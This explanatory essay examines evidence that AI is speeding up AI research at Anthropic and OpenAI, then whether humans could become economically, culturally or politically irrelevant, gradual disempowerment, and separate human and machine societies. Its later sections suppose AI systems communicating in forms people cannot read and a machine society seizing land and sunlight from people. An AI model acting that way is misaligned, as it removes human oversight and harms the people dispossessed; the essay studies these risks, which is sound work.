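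In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each added eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since it measures quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what the increase would imply if the new code were as good and as concise as the old. In every economic model he used, a researcher's output more than doubled. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, and the one about quality is an obvious one to doubt, because AI can easily write long code.

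### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts. METR could only say where it relied on the removed evidence, and it acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgment more than would be ideal.

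Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace. A British parliamentary committee later asked for the basis of the redactions. White (2026), head of the company's UK and Ireland business, replied on 4 December that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions but would not give the committee the unredacted report.

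McCandlish's argument is reasonable, since competitors would want a working method for speeding up AI research. But outsiders get less information than they need, because the company that gains from secrecy also decides what to keep secret. Bot Mutiny mentions two other weaknesses. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, and one member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company. That person declined the offer, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed their work.

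Anthropic's statements from August show why outside access is useful. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company's public risk report said AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa writes that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. The company's central estimate there was a speedup of just under two times, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also called a speedup of more than two times "plausible". METR used figures from that version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 times.

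METR published a separate review of the August report on the same day as its main assessment. In that review, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In May, METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey with too few people and questions that were too coarse.

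The redactions matter most for predictions. METR saw no strongly diminishing returns, and no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. If that is right, it weakens some objections to the idea of a software explosion. But METR has little confidence in its current view of the bottlenecks, which changed several times as it received more detail, and the redactions prevent outsiders from testing that view.

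### How much research AI can do alone

METR heard that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mostly by assisting people, and that it cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. But researchers mentioned "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon do so.

Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Ramez Naam, a technology writer and novelist, points out that on the same chart AI collaborates on or leads more than 90 per cent of the work but completes none of it autonomously. "Leads" therefore describes work that people still supervise. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings.

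Thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The rise since February has been fast, but people first hand over the work that AI does well, so the last quarter of the work may take far longer to automate than the first.

OpenAI made a similar claim in *Research acceleration*, also in September. It said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system needs a lot of that direction. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took the agents four to eight hours.

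Kirgis and colleagues tested less well-defined work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), the experiment that Salvaggio cites. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on questions from two unpublished papers, so they could not have learned the answers in training. The papers' authors rejected both results. A repeat on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and companies have released stronger models since. Still, the experiment tested whether agents can recognize when an approach has failed and choose a better one, which counts of code and completed tasks don't measure.

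METR's speed-training test supports the same conclusion. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.8 made a real improvement of about 1.5 per cent and GPT-5.5 about 1 per cent, while the apparent gains of two older models were random noise. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70 per cent of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, but that many weren't very original. People working on the contest had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, so an assistant that tests such ideas for them could save them a lot of work even if it had no brilliant ideas.

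### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

In September 2026, before METR published its assessment, Naam argued that the self-improvement loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself, let alone run away. He bases the figure on a model of the loop's strength and on what he considers the best current data. On the scale that Cunningham and colleagues use, a loop sustains itself once its strength exceeds 1, and Naam puts the current strength at about 0.1 to 0.2. At that strength, an initial gain of 10 points would lead to another 1 or 2 points, then a fraction of a point more, and the total would settle between about 11 and 12.5.

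Naam distinguishes five types of AI self-improvement, from making researchers more productive to a runaway loop. He sees real progress on the first type and on the second, in which powerful models train smaller ones. He also expects autonomous self-improvement to arrive eventually, but doubts that it would become a runaway loop without a major conceptual breakthrough.

Much of his evidence concerns how long AI can work on real research without help. OpenAI's models succeeded without human intervention on 86 per cent of tasks at the company that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average. One would have expected GPT-5.6 Sol to reach that success rate on tasks of about four hours, based on benchmark scores. AI 2027, a well-known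 scenario of rapid AI progress, had forecast about eleven hours by July.

The comparison is rough, as Naam acknowledges, because OpenAI's tasks differ from the benchmark's. Researchers may also give a better model harder jobs, which could keep its success rate flat while its ability rises. But a sixteenfold gap is too large to ignore. Naam's later post, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds data from Google and argues that the gap at OpenAI kept growing between June and October.

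METR's assessment supports Naam on autonomy, since it too describes AI mainly as an assistant. It is also consistent with his view that AI will become superhuman first in fields where answers are easy to check, because most tasks on the index are of that kind. But it weakens his argument that feedback must be weak because AI has little autonomy. If METR is right, Anthropic roughly doubled its pace while people still ran the research. Naam also relies on strongly diminishing returns, and METR did not find them, which counts against him, though his evidence comes mostly from OpenAI and METR's comes entirely from Anthropic. He says he uses little data from Anthropic because the company has not released any that is as detailed.

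METR's figures also allow a rough check on Naam's number. If progress is twice as fast, and would have been 1.2 times as fast without the added help from AI, then AI multiplied the pace by about 1.7. Anthropic's models had gained 16 index points by the release of Opus 4.8, so the speedup is about 3 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues' threshold for a self-sustaining loop is 15 per cent per point, or about 7 per cent using the faster estimate of algorithmic progress. The loop would therefore have to be two to five times stronger to sustain itself, which puts it closer to the threshold than Naam thinks.

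The true gap could be smaller. The threshold concerns research effort, and doubling the effort usually less than doubles the pace, so effort may have risen by much more than 1.7 times. If it tripled, the gain would be about 7 per cent per point and the loop would be near the lower threshold. But the unreleased models have probably gained further points, which would lower the gain per point for the same speed-up. METR's result therefore doesn't show that the loop already sustains itself, but it also gives little reason to be confident that it won't soon.

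Thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That could happen if each new model speeds up AI development more than the last, but one comparison between two periods is not enough to tell whether it does. Even the doubling surprised METR's team, according to Thezvi, so forecasts in either direction deserve some suspicion.

### AI teaching AI and AI helping people

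The speed-up could come from two activities. A model can teach its successor by writing training examples, grading answers or supervising its behavior. It can also help people do their work, for example by writing the code for an experiment. Only the first activity resembles the machine-to-machine teaching that the argument began with.

METR's finding that AI mainly assists people describes who is in charge of the research, not how much people and AI each contribute. An engineer might decide to train a new model on a million programming problems, have the current model write the problems, and have it grade the new model's attempts. Under METR's account, this would count as assistance because a person is running the project, even though one model is teaching another.

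The staff polls are no better as a guide, because employees report how much faster they work, which mostly misses what models teach one another. If generated examples made the next model better at mathematics, the index would rise even if no employee felt more productive. The reported speedup could also rise without any teaching, if Claude got better at fixing bugs.

A company could separate the two effects by training two successor models with the same staff, chips and time, while keeping all examples and grades from earlier models out of the training of one of them. The difference in their scores would show what the teaching added. This experiment would be very expensive, and no public source reports one for a leading model. Smaller experiments with synthetic data and self-training show that teaching can work, but not how much of Anthropic's progress depends on it.

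Bot Mutiny notes that METR's public report does not break down the acceleration, or AI's share of it, by stage of training. No public source measures how much each successive model adds to the pace, and whether the loop sustains itself depends on that amount. No outside group has published a comparable study of research at OpenAI or Google.

Thezvi's *AI #196* reports that in November OpenAI published how the *perplexity* of its models has improved over time and asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It would give outsiders a second way to track progress, one that doesn't depend on which benchmarks are chosen, but it would not show how much of that progress came from AI. Anthropic has some of the relevant records. METR saw the company's figures on efficiency and model strength for the main stages of training, and on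 how much of the progress the company credits to particular employees.

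## In what sense humans could become irrelevant

Claude writes most of the code at Anthropic, but people still run the research. Even if AI systems took over running the research, the fourth claim in the chain would remain unsettled. People can stop mattering in one domain and still matter in another, so four domains need to be considered separately.

| Domain | What human irrelevance would mean |
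|---|---|
| Growth of AI knowledge | AI systems would learn just as much without human data, checks or research |
| Production | The economy would produce nearly as much if nobody worked |
| Culture | Language, stories and customs would develop the same way whatever people said or made |
| Decisions | Laws, investments and the use of resources would not depend on what people chose |

Suppose a woman owns a company that AI systems run. She does no work and doesn't understand how the company makes its products, so production would continue without her. But if she can close a factory or give the profits away, she still has a great deal of influence over the company's decisions. Medieval serfs were in the opposite position, since the estate depended on their labor but they had little say in how the lord ran it.

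Irrelevance is also different from extinction. People could add nothing to an economy and still live comfortably on its output, as many retired people do now. An engineered virus could wipe people out while the economy still needed their work. But irrelevance might make extinction more likely, because whoever controlled food and energy would lose nothing by neglecting people.

### Learning from machines

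AI systems can teach people as well as each other, so people might keep up with machine knowledge by learning it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, using AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself. They searched its internal numbers for concepts, meaning patterns that explained why it preferred one line of play to another. They kept the concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. These filters removed more than 98 per cent of the candidates, including some that were familiar ideas or worked in only one position.

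Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts each. Next they studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, without any explanation in words. Finally they attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|
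| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square. AlphaZero moved it further, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then brought the bishop back to that same square. The pawn's new position let White later sacrifice the queen and come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost the game.

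The players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. Every player received the lesson, so the study can't show how much they would have improved through practice alone. Schut and colleagues also note that the lesson may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves, and call the result a proof of concept.

There is much more evidence from Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, rated more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare each move's chance of winning with that of the program's own best move. The quality of human play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after such programs appeared.

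Memorizing the program's moves can't explain the whole improvement. About 60 per cent of human moves differed from the program's choice, and those moves got better too. Moves after the twentieth also improved, and by that point 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence not found in any earlier recorded game. Players also began to leave familiar sequences sooner. Before AlphaGo, the first new move in a game scored 0.61 points lower on the study's quality index than other moves. Afterwards, the gap was 0.09.

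*Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite chess players, also describes a natural experiment that suggests AI caused the improvement in Go. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new software, did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did.

### Whether people could keep pace

*Computers and chess masters* summarizes other research, which found that the gains in Go leveled off in less than two years, at about two percentage points, and that younger players gained the most. Machines improved faster. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that one version of AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, 3–0 in 2017. A few months later, that version lost 89–11 to its successor, AlphaGo Zero.

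According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human player has exceeded 3,900 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the standard Elo formula, even a human rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it. Human players are therefore already irrelevant to advancing machine knowledge of Go. They still matter to the game's culture, since Lee Sedol's defeat brought Go wider attention and people continue to play each other.

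*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) examines when machine discoveries last among people. The 1,155 participants earned points by moving through a network. The best strategy was to accept three early losses to reach much larger rewards, but people tended not to do this. The participants formed 30 groups of five generations each, and members of every generation after the first could watch and copy someone from the previous one. In half of the groups, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines.

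Only one of the 600 people in the all-human groups discovered the strategy. In the groups that started with machines, people learned it readily, and 9 of the 15 groups still used it in the last generation, long after the machines had gone. Many people in those 15 groups understood the strategy, since between 30 and 50 per cent described it in their own words.

Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine discovery can change human culture if people would rarely find it themselves, can learn it, and can see that it works better. In their pilot tests, people could not learn or pass on strategies that required long, exact sequences of actions. AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, shows the same limit outside the laboratory. Its predictions are excellent, but biologists have not yet gained new intuitions from them about how proteins fold.

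On this evidence, human learning could not keep pace with rapid growth in machine knowledge across many fields. But people can add to this knowledge without understanding all of it. A patient in a drug trial adds to medical knowledge without knowing any pharmacology, and a scientist who grasped 1 per cent of a field might still choose a better experiment than a machine. People would become irrelevant to the growth of AI knowledge only when their data, checks and questions stopped improving it. That has largely happened in Go, but not in medicine or literary translation, where the results that matter are the effects on patients and readers.

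### Wages when machines can do every job

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) analyzes an economy with *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing power. This includes physical work, which computers do by controlling machines. He also assumes that computing power keeps growing without limit.

The model divides work into *bottleneck* work, which must grow or become endlessly more valuable for the economy to keep growing, and *supplementary* work, which doesn't need to grow. Restrepo suggests producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science as examples of bottleneck work, while supplementary work might include crafts, hospitality and academic economics.

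Restrepo proves that the economy eventually automates all the bottleneck work. If only people did some essential task, its supply would stay fixed while everything else grew, and its price would rise until using machines became worthwhile. People can still do the task, but an hour of their work is then worth only the computing power it saves. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work,

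output = A·(Q + H)

Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power needed to replicate all human work, and A is the output per unit of computing power. Total wages are A·H, and labor's share of income is H/(Q + H). The table uses made-up values, with A = 1 and H = 100.

| Computing power (Q) | Output | Total wages | Labor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
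| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

Output grows fifty-fold in this example, but wages do not grow. By Restrepo's estimates, labor's share could become far smaller. Ten billion human brains would perform about 10²⁸ operations a second at the top of his range, and the world's computers might one day perform 10⁵⁴. Supplementary work doesn't protect wages either, because wages can't rise above the cost of having a machine do the job.

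Restrepo also finds that average wages end up higher than before AGI. One reason is that workers could go on trading with each other as if the machines did not exist, so as a group they can't end up worse off. But Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out in *Discussion*, a comment on Restrepo's paper, that this compares full automation with none. Today's workers already use machines that make their labor more valuable. A truck driver earns more than a porter because the truck can carry so much, and if trucks can drive themselves, the driver may have to accept a porter's wage.

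*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) finds that wages collapse if human tasks can only get so complex and machines eventually do all of them. If enough harder tasks always remain for people, wages may rise forever. Wages could also fall before full automation if machines took over jobs faster than the economy built up the capital that makes the remaining workers productive.

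### What comparative advantage protects

People sometimes answer such fears with the theory of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo made famous. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, describe the argument with an old comparison of people to ants. An AGI might trade even with ants, because its time would always have some other use.

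Suppose an AI system on one chip can write 100 reports or pack 50 parcels an hour, while a person can write 1 report or pack 5 parcels. If the person packs parcels for an hour, the AI system saves six minutes, in which it can write 10 more reports. The person could have written only 1 report in that hour, so both gain from any wage worth between 1 and 10 reports an hour.

That wage may still be too low to live on. An hour of the person's packing is worth at most six minutes of the chip's time. If the chip costs $50 an hour to run, the person can earn up to $5 an hour, but if the cost falls to $2, the person can earn only up to 20 cents. Packing still pays better than writing reports, which would bring in 2 cents. But someone who needs $3 an hour for food and rent can't survive on 20 cents, even if both sides gain from the trade.

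The fall in wages would do no harm if everything people buy became cheaper at the same rate. This is effectively what happens in Restrepo's model, because it assumes that computing power and labor together can make everything. They can't make land or minerals. Thompson and colleagues mention rare earths as a scarce input that could limit growth even with AGI, and Korinek and Suh find that such scarcity can make the fall in wages worse. If data center operators outbid people for land and energy, rent could rise while wages fell along with the price of computing.

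Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee people any particular job either. Restrepo explains that when one trading partner is far larger, it produces both goods and its costs determine the price. With millions of chips available, some would be used to pack parcels instead of writing reports, so no customer would pay a person more than the price of 2 reports to pack a parcel.

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) estimates that industrialization raised the average return to labor to about twenty times what people need to subsist, because labor was the scarce resource. Average wages would therefore have to fall by about 95 per cent to reach subsistence level, though people with below-average wages would reach it much sooner.

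### Work that only people can do

Restrepo's result depends on machines being able to do every essential task. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) instead assumes that they can never do some essential physical work. It uses a standard formula in which physical work always earns a fixed fraction of income, β. Labor's share then settles at β instead of falling to zero, so if β were 0.3, people would keep 30 per cent of a growing economy. This holds only if machines can't do the work at any price. If they could do it at enormous expense, wages could rise only as high as that expense.

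*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) replies to Restrepo that people "will indeed be missed" because they have to verify what machines do. It predicts that human work will move toward choosing goals, checking results and taking responsibility when something goes wrong. This fits the evidence that AI improves most slowly where checks are slow or missing. But this work keeps people relevant only while they check some things better than machines do, or while the law requires a human to answer for mistakes, and a legislature could change such a law.

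Some work is valuable because a human does it. Thompson and colleagues cite sport, where spectators care about human struggle. Such work could support many livelihoods, but the economy could grow without it. They also expect the transition to be slow. A study they cite estimated that, for tasks computer vision can already do, employing people would still make economic sense for decades even if the cost of automating halved every year.

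If labor's share did fall toward zero, people's incomes would depend on what they owned. People who each owned part of the data centers could be irrelevant to production and still be very rich. Thompson and colleagues warn that if a few shareholders owned everything, those shareholders might gain so much political power that workers no longer received even what their labor was worth.

### Gradual disempowerment

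*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues in six steps that people could lose influence over decisions without any AI system seizing power.

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without meaning to, because the systems need human work and thought.
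3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Problems spread between systems, because a company with economic power can use it to change laws in its favor and so gain more.
6. If the systems all drift away from what people want, people lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes, and may eventually be unable to meet their basic needs.

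The second and third steps rest on the idea that institutions serve people partly because they need people. Labor has received about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies can sell coffee to people because other companies pay those people to work. A government that depends on income taxes has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and fairly content. If it taxed the profits of AI companies instead, it would have less reason to care what citizens thought.

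Institutions serve people in large part because they need them, but they can also serve people they don't need. Governments compete for the votes of pensioners, who do no paid work, although working people may support pensions partly because they expect to grow old themselves. Countries that live off oil offer another rough comparison. Several of them tax their citizens lightly and give them little say, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one for more than half a century since. The third step is therefore plausible as a tendency, but how quickly people lose influence may depend on how strong the institutions are beforehand.

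Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay prosperous but control a shrinking share of the economy, and most of the economy might end up devoted to computations that serve no human purpose. In *absolute disempowerment*, people, like the parcel packer on 20 cents an hour, can't afford necessities even though the economy is rich. Redistribution could prevent absolute disempowerment but leave relative disempowerment in place.

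The argument also applies to culture, because AI can replace people as artists and companions. In Brinkmann and colleagues' experiment, people copied machines because they could see that the machines scored more points, and they benefited from doing so. Songs and political ideas have no such score. If machine-made culture spread because it held attention best, it could change what people value without their deciding that the change was an improvement. AI systems might also develop customs among themselves that people can't follow, but that would be closer to separate societies than to human irrelevance.

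It is hard to predict how far any of this would go. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) argues that AI gives researchers a more precise picture of a culture but makes it harder to forecast where that culture is heading, because AI is now changing it.

### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual disempowerment scenario leaves out much of how societies behave. In the scenario, every feedback makes matters worse, as when companies use their profits to win laws that increase those profits. But people who see the danger can resist, for example by striking or by electing a government that limits automation. On a small scale, local opposition has stopped some American data centers.

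Expectations alone can also change events. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could similarly transform politics before such AI exists, and he calls this transformation a "social singularity". He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it.

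Kulveit and colleagues had already considered whether people would notice and coordinate, and they argued that noticing may not be enough. A company that insists on human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that resists automation may fall behind its rivals. Companies that profit from automation can also spend their growing wealth on influencing governments and public opinion, the two forces most likely to restrain them.

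Jedlička is right that a forecast is incomplete if it leaves out serious opposition. But Kulveit and colleagues do discuss voting, strikes and boycotts, and they propose ways to slow the process. They don't explain when resistance succeeds, and Jedlička doesn't either, although he lists social mechanisms. He doesn't claim that resistance would make the future safe. He expects that AI could cause major social conflict, which might end with people in firmer control or with rival governments automating faster.

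If people matter to institutions partly because they are needed, resistance is much more likely to succeed early than late. A strike hurts an employer only while it needs workers, and refusing to pay income tax hurts a government only while it relies on that tax. People who acted early could use this bargaining power to gain a share in the data centers or a legal veto over how AI companies use those centers, and Norway's example suggests that such rights can last. Once machines had taken over the work, people would have to rely on laws and votes that governments had less reason to respect.

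## What separate human and AI societies would require

People could lose influence to AI systems, or the two groups could separate, each dealing mainly with its own kind. Separation is a matter of degree, because the groups can be apart in some respects and closely connected in others.

| | What separation would mean | A human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Language | AI systems mostly communicate in forms that people can't follow | Traders who use a dialect their customers don't understand |
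| Trade | Each side buys and sells mainly with its own kind | Neighboring countries under an embargo |
| Law | Each side has its own rules and courts | The medieval Church, which tried priests in its own courts |
| Territory | Each side lives or operates mainly in its own places | A closed monastery |

AI systems that exchange key-value caches are already slightly separate from humans in language, since people can't read a cache. But they run in buildings people own, on electricity people pay for, and under human law.

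For separation to last, human and AI societies would each have to be able to do without the other, which is much harder than rarely dealing with each other. If a country buys only 1 per cent of its goods abroad, but that 1 per cent includes all its insulin, some of its people can't live without foreign trade.

### Who leaves whom

For more than 150 years, writers have imagined people and machines parting. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) traces the idea to the English novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 that people were creating their own successors. He expected people to live with these machines much as horses and dogs live with people. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), the inhabitants of an isolated country instead destroy most of their machinery because they fear that machines are evolving and will come to dominate them. This is closer to abolition than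 separation, because it leaves no machine society.

The scientist J. D. Bernal suggested in 1929 that humanity might divide into two branches. People in one branch would replace parts of their bodies with machinery and might live in space, in hollow globes ten miles across that each held twenty or thirty thousand people. Those in the other would give up technology for a simpler life closer to nature. Bernal called this possibility "the most unexpected, but not necessarily the most improbable". The two branches would occupy different territory and eventually differ in almost every other way, but both would descend from people.

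In John W. Campbell's story "The Machine" (1935), a machine meets all the needs of a humanlike race on another planet, and they grow helpless and worship it as a god. It then leaves them completely so that they can learn to look after themselves. In Stanisław Lem's "Golem XIV", published in full in 1981, the separation is mainly one of language. A military supercomputer loses interest in war, lectures scientists on the limits of the human mind, and finally stops answering them, though it stays where it is.

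In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies everything they need. They depend on it completely, and their civilization ends when its repair system breaks down.

More recent writers have imagined a planned division. In *Robot* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined Earth reserved for ordinary people, who would live on taxes from companies run by robots. The law would require anyone who wanted to become more powerful than a human to move to space. One scenario in the physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) is a similar arrangement on Earth, with zones for machines, zones for people and mixed zones, and property rights to protect the boundaries.

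The economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) is about *ems*, computer copies of human brains. They crowd into a few dense cities because many of them think about a thousand times faster than people, so messages from far away seem very slow to them. Humans live elsewhere, mostly retired, on income from investments in the em economy. The two societies drift apart because they live at such different speeds.

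In all three arrangements, people keep a claim on the machine economy through taxes, land or investments. People and machines occupy separate territory, but their trade and law are not fully separate.

### Four conditions for lasting separation

A lasting separation of any depth would have to meet four conditions.

1. AI systems gain more from one another than they do from people.
2. AI systems can run and repair the physical things they depend on.
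3. People can live without AI systems.
4. Neither side takes what the other needs.

AI systems already learn a great deal from one another, and human players no longer have anything to teach Go programs. But AI systems' medical knowledge would become less reliable if they cut themselves off from patients, instruments and doctors' judgments.

Counting messages can make AI systems look more separate from people than they are. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes two AI assistants that try to book the same holiday accommodation, one for a user who wants to be near the beach and the other for a user who wants good public transport. One assistant gives way in return for a payment, which it can spend on something its user wants more. Suppose this takes 200 messages between the assistants and one instruction from each user. About 99 per cent of the messages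 then pass between the assistants, but without the two users there would be nothing to negotiate. Separation would require AI systems to benefit from one another themselves, which they could do only if they had aims of their own and could choose their partners.

AI systems are much further from running the physical infrastructure they depend on. Samuel Butler noted in 1863 that machines needed people to fuel them, repair them and build new ones, and later writers wrote stories about this need. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot" into English, rebellious robots surround the last people in the factory, who have only the formula for making more robots to bargain with. In Joseph Kelleam's story "Rust" (1939), robots outlive humanity but fail to build successors before they corrode.

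Like Kelleam's robots, today's AI systems cannot maintain themselves. If a fifth of the world's working AI chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, only 11 per cent would still work after ten years. Replacing them without human help would mean mining raw materials, building and running chip factories, keeping power stations running, and making robots that could repair all of this as well as each other. AI systems are far better at writing software than at such work. Tomašev and colleagues mention proposals for software that would own and operate power grids or fleets of robots, but these are a long way from a machine economy that can maintain itself. AI systems could also pay people to do the repairs, but the two societies would then be trading with each other.

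People, on the other hand, could still live without AI systems, as almost everyone did until recently. This will get harder if hospitals, banks and power companies lay off the staff who know how to do the work without AI. A country could preserve some of those skills, for example by training doctors to make diagnoses without AI. But it would have to pay for skills it rarely used, and a rival that didn't would have more money for other things.

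Butler expected machines to treat people well as long as they needed human help with repairs and reproduction. If he was right, self-sufficient machines could leave people alone but would have lost a reason to treat them well. This makes the fourth condition, that neither side takes what the other needs, the hardest to meet.

### When one side grows much faster

The two societies' economies might grow at very different speeds. Suppose they start at equal size, and the AI economy doubles every year while the human one grows by 3 per cent.

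| Years after separation | Machine economy | Human economy | Human share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 32 | 1.16 | 3.5% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.34 | 0.13% |

In this example, the human economy has grown by a third, and people might be quite content. But the machine economy is now more than 700 times as large and may need land, water or energy that people also need.

Greater efficiency would reduce this pressure but not remove it. Suppose the machine economy starts by using 2 per cent of the world's electricity, its output doubles every year, and its electricity use doubles only each time its output quadruples. After ten years it would use 32 times as much electricity, or 64 per cent of what the world used at the start. Unless supply had grown a lot by then, people would have to use less electricity or the machine economy would have to stop growing.

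Veitas and Weinbaum (2014), in *A World of Views*, imagine a network of humans, machines and mixed organizations that live by different values and cooperate only when they want to. They think future abundance will in practice end competition for limited resources. This is possible if demand levels off. But if an economy and its energy use both doubled every year, within ten years it would use up an energy supply a thousand times as large as its needs at the start.

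### The case that the gap ends in dispossession

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about superintelligent AI, thinks people would lose everything to a far more powerful machine society. He rejects the hope that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, so machines would give up almost nothing by letting Earth keep its share. Yudkowsky replies that a man with $170 billion doesn't give a stranger $77 just because it is an equally tiny fraction of his wealth.

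In an essay passage quoted in the forum post *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, Yudkowsky argues that people could not rely on trade with the machines to pay for their sunlight. Comparative advantage means that both sides can gain from trade, but it doesn't make trade the stronger side's best option. It didn't save horses from the glue factory when cars arrived. It also didn't protect Native Americans from European settlers, because Native Americans' labor was not necessarily worth more to the settlers than their land.

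For example, suppose a family's work is worth $500 a year to the machines, while solar panels on the family's land would bring in $5,000. The machines would gain at most $500 a year by hiring the family, but $5,000 a year, minus the cost of taking the land, by seizing it. If the machines had to respect property rights, the family could rent out the land for up to $5,000 a year and live better than before. The family is protected by its legal title to the land, and comparative advantage doesn't make anyone respect that title.

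Readers in the forum discussions raise two objections. One, in the comments on the post about horses, is that the machines would have no reason to collect Earth's share of the sunlight if the same effort would produce more value elsewhere. This might protect people for a while, but not once the machines had run out of better projects.

The other objection, from a reply in *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, is that superintelligences might care about people a little. Even slight concern could be enough for them to leave Earth alone if doing so cost half a billionth of their income. People spend far larger shares of their income on nature reserves. Refuting the argument from trade therefore doesn't show that people would lose Earth.

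*On Eating the Sun* gives a reason to doubt that concern for people would be enough on its own. If the machines competed, those that gathered more energy and hardware would have an advantage over those that held back for people's sake. A coordinated machine society could hold back more and might avoid choices that are hard to reverse. The paper suggests that such a society would still use up the Sun, because it could later convert the machines it had built to other uses.

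Yudkowsky's argument is strong when one side can take what it wants at almost no risk, but he assumes that machines already have this power. The argument applies less to earlier years, when machines would still depend on human factories and might lose a conflict. Arrangements that both sides made in those years might last.

### The case that law, property and trade could hold

Hanson expects ems to leave human retirees their wealth because the same laws protect ems' own savings and contracts. If ems seized the retirees' property, other owners would have reason to fear losing theirs. Working people support pensions partly out of similar self-interest.

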